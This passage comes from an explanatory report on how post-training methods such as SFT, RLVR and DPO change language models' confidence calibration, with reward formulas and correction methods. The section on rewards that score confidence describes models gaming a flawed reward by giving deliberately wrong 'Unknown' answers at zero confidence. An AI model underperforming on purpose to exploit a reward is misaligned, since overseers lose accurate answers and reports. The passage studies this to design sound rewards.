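| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| Content moderation (used in training) | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest, also moderation (new) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

SFT gave better calibration than RLVR on all four datasets, while RLVR gave higher accuracy on three and did not worsen calibration on any. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on CommonsenseQA was its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum was 0.973 at the start, 0.986 after RLVR and 0.873 after SFT. In that case, RLVR raised confidence slightly and accuracy a little more, which narrowed the gap between them.

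Confidence was already high before training because the model chose an answer while reasoning and then only copied that choice as its answer letter. When Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses to each CommonsenseQA training question from the untrained 8B model, the answer letter had a probability above 0.99 in 99.85% of them.

They confirmed this by replacing the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question that led to a different letter. The model switched to the new letter 99.4% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The letter's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and is only weak evidence that the option is right. RLVR also has almost no moderate-probability responses to reinforce, since it can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces.

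Part of SFT's advantage over RLVR may come from skipping the reasoning, because the SFT model learned to give the answer letter immediately while the RLVR model reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the version of each trained model that did best on the test questions, which somewhat inflates both methods' results.

A larger problem is that the starting models, which the paper calls base models, had almost certainly been through post-training already. They could follow instructions to think in one part of a reply and answer in another, and the paper's appendix treats them as instruction-tuned. According to *Know When You're Wrong*, training for the Qwen3 models already ends with GRPO. Earlier reinforcement learning may therefore have contributed to the initial ECE of 0.168, and the experiment can't show what RLVR does to a well-calibrated model.

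### RLVR on a true base model

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on mathematics and advanced science.

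| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |

After RLVR, the ECE equals the error rate on both HotpotQA and the other datasets (0.37 and 0.46), as it would if the model stated 100% confidence on practically every answer. The AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with this. The base model's mean confidence was at most about 0.93, so RLVR raised confidence on both. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, more than confidence did, so the gap between them narrowed. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the gap widened.

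One auditor could therefore find that RLVR improved calibration in a field that resembles the training questions, while another finds that the same training harmed it in a different field. Stated confidence rose as a side effect, because the reward did not cover it and the researchers asked for it only in the tests.

Ma and colleagues tracked a similar run step by step, training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and testing it on the 2024 AIME, a school competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This is probably stated confidence, because the combined probability of all the tokens in a long solution would be far lower. Calibration error from overconfident bins grew from 0.312 to 0.362, only half as much as confidence, presumably because accuracy also rose. The AIME has just 30 problems a year, and this model too had already been post-trained, so the run is better evidence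 that confidence rose than of exactly how much calibration worsened.

### Evidence against a simple rule

*Know When You're Wrong* describes a comparison in which SFT, GRPO and DPO each started from the same post-trained Qwen3-4B and used the same training data. These are averages over seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
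| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". By these averages, ECE improved under both, and only DPO's AUROC got worse.

SFT appears to improve calibration in this comparison, but it caused most of the miscalibration in Olmo 2. These results are compatible because the term covers different kinds of training. Olmo 2's developers taught a base model to respond to all sorts of requests. In this comparison, the researchers trained an already overconfident model on the same seven tasks they tested it on, including examples where it had to judge whether its own answer was right. This second kind of training fits confidence to accuracy almost directly. An auditor who knows only that a developer used SFT can't tell whether it raised or lowered confidence.

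Which steps raise or correct confidence can also depend on when the auditor measures it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. One version learned from a stronger model's correct solutions (SFT), and another went through RLVR. The third used on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token. The researchers scored confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. This score can rank problems or solutions, but it isn't a probability, so ECE can't be calculated for it.

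| Measure | Start | SFT | RLVR | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before reasoning | 0.594 | 0.526 | 0.320 | 0.644 |
| Accuracy, vote among all solutions | 46.2% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% | 46.4% | 54.4% | 62.8% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RLVR model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of any model's. Keeping only its most confident solutions raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while the same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 points for each of the other two trained models. During reasoning, the SFT model's confidence was the best guide to which attempts to abandon early, though its lead over the distilled model was less than half a point on one of the competition sets.

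Three of the four problem sets are small, but the contrast before reasoning was even sharper on the largest set (500 problems), where the AUROC was 0.255 for RLVR and 0.734 for distillation. All the models came from one starting model, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. A claim such as "RLVR ruins confidence" is incomplete without the point at which confidence was measured.

### Guesses and blanks

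RLVR usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, and many tests score it the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) argues that this encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They propose a penalty for errors, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, build on. The scorer chooses a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

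p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t. In the beam example, suppose the model's confidence of 0.72 is well calibrated. Whether it should answer then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.12 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −1.80 |

The argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would report 95% confidence in the guess, since it could report 30% instead. To shape the reported confidence, the reward has to depend on it as well as on the answer.

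### Rewards that score the confidence

The penalty rule can be turned into such a reward. The model answers and states a confidence q, and the scorer then draws the threshold at random. If q is above the threshold, the answer counts. Otherwise it scores as a blank. Suppose low thresholds are likelier than high ones, with density 2(1 − t). Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

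and a wrong one earns

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −q².

This is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, although they arrived at it by subtracting the squared error of the confidence (the Brier score) from the usual 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. At p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.5, and 0.40 for stating 1. When q = p, the average reward is p², which increases with p, so deliberately giving a worse answer would lower it.

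For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03 after training with this reward and 0.37 after ordinary RLVR, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21, which was lower than the base model's 0.40 but still large.

A small change to the reward formula can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the reward is only the negative squared error of the stated confidence, with nothing for being right, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Keeping the reward of 1 for a correct answer but doubling the squared error only partly solves the problem. A model that states its true chance of being correct, p, then earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so on hard questions the model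 still earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model with each of these rewards. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
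| Right or wrong, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, roughly as the algebra predicts. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the doubled penalty made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. The formula shows when giving up would score better than trying to answer, but not whether a model will learn to give up during training. Reporting ECE without accuracy would hide the problem completely, because a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated.

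Even a sound reward can fail in practice. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout a 437-step run with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly. One possible cause is that the model nearly always stated about 0.9, so training had few other values to reinforce. Yaldiz and colleagues found the same problem with answer letters. This lack of variety would also explain why supervised training on confidence helps when it comes before reinforcement learning. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), that order improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested.

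Researchers also disagree about whether rewarding honest confidence lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the reward from Damani and colleagues gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO on competition mathematics. They attribute this to a conflict during training, because an overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer high-confidence responses, which are also the ones most likely to be right. This doesn't contradict the algebra above, which describes the optimum and not how training reaches it. They therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that each reward changes only its own part of the response. The target for confidence also includes the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question, which is less noisy than a single outcome. On five mathematics sets, their method lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.435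 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy.

Yaldiz and colleagues propose training the answer letter's probability towards 1 if the answer is right, and towards 1/k, an even spread over all k options, if it is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the 8B model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106, but also lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points. The target still leaves some overconfidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average target is p + (1 − p)/k, which is 0.76 for p = 0.7 with five options and 0.85 with two.

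For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, Leng and colleagues instead trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, this lowered a Llama model's ECE on school mathematics by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

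adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average r)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence and s is the stated confidence. Confidence above 0.5 then pays for answers that score above average and costs the model for the rest. But the formula is a straight line in s, so the model earns most by stating 1 when it expects to beat the average and 0 when it doesn't. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets no particular reward for a confidence of 0.7.

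### Correcting a finished model

An auditor usually can't retrain a model but may be able to correct its confidence. Temperature scaling, which removed most of the calibration error in Mariya's medical audit, replaces each option's probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where T is a single number fitted to graded answers. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities. In the beam example, the four options have probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.04, and T = 2 lowers the first to 0.50.

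*BaseCal*, the method that Tan, Yang and colleagues tested on Olmo 2, needs no graded answers. It feeds the post-trained model's answer to the base model and uses the base model's average token probability as the confidence. A cheaper version learns to convert the post-trained model's internal state into the base model's, using a single linear formula. That such a simple conversion works at all suggests that post-training obscures the information about uncertainty without destroying it. The ECE for Llama 3.1 8B shows how far each method gets:

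| Questions | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Base model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 |

The two corrections work about equally well on the first two sets. On the other three, using the base model's probability still leaves an ECE of 0.19 to 0.30, so this correction is not always enough. It also requires the base model, which developers of closed models don't release.

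If retraining is possible, a short round of fine-tuning on questions from the field can improve calibration. Xiao and colleagues used this to lower the expected calibration error (ECE) of preference-tuned models from 14–20% to 2–7%. They also describe a point beyond which further gains in accuracy come with worse calibration.

### Taking a correction to a new field

A correction fitted in one field can fail in another. In the invented audit, the post-trained model was well calibrated on the 300 easier control questions, so a temperature fitted to them would be close to 1 and would leave the overconfidence of 0.236 in structural engineering almost unchanged.

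Tan, Yang and colleagues measured this loss by fitting a correction on one of four question sets and testing it on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, switching sets raised the ECE of temperature scaling by 0.089 on average, but did not raise the ECE of the *BaseCal* version that uses less compute. *BaseCal* was therefore more stable, but not necessarily better. Its average ECE on the four sets was about 0.20 before the switch, compared with 0.06 for temperature scaling, so temperature scaling probably still had the lower ECE afterward.

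More flexible corrections do not transfer more reliably to new questions. Yaldiz and colleagues used isotonic regression to fit a rising step curve from confidence to accuracy on one set of moderation questions, then applied it to another. On the new set, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.016 for the RLVR version of the 8B model, but only from 0.122 to 0.110 for the 4B model. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) tested a separate confidence estimator, trained on HotpotQA, on other question sets. The estimator's Brier score reached 0.184 early in training, then worsened to 0.258 as training continued.

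Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at what such training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. They used a small linear formula to read the prediction from the model's internal state. The questions came from science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out some topics in each for testing. On those topics, the trained confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual probabilities, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training.

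The researchers then compared trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model's probability is concentrated on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log k.

H is the entropy of the option probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and k is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

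On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test topics were much closer to the training topics, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Models' confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other question sets. It began to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training questions.

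Consistency is often a useful guide to accuracy, because a model that has learned a subject well tends to give right answers consistently. It fails when the model has learned something false. Suppose a model has learned a wrong rule for beams and gives the wrong answer, "four", a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three options 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88, although the right answer has a probability of only 0.01. A confidence score trained on medical questions would probably rate this answer highly. In structural engineering, such a score would catch questions on which the model's answers vary but miss those on which it is consistently wrong, which are the errors an engineer most needs to know about.

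Any correction therefore needs testing on graded answers from the new field that weren't used to fit it. With 200 questions, an auditor could fit a temperature on half and test it on the rest. Training a confidence score would take far more questions, since Yax and colleagues used between about 10,000 and 100,000 per set. A temperature also can't pick out the questions where the wrong beam rule applies, but it can lower the model's average confidence in the field to match its accuracy.
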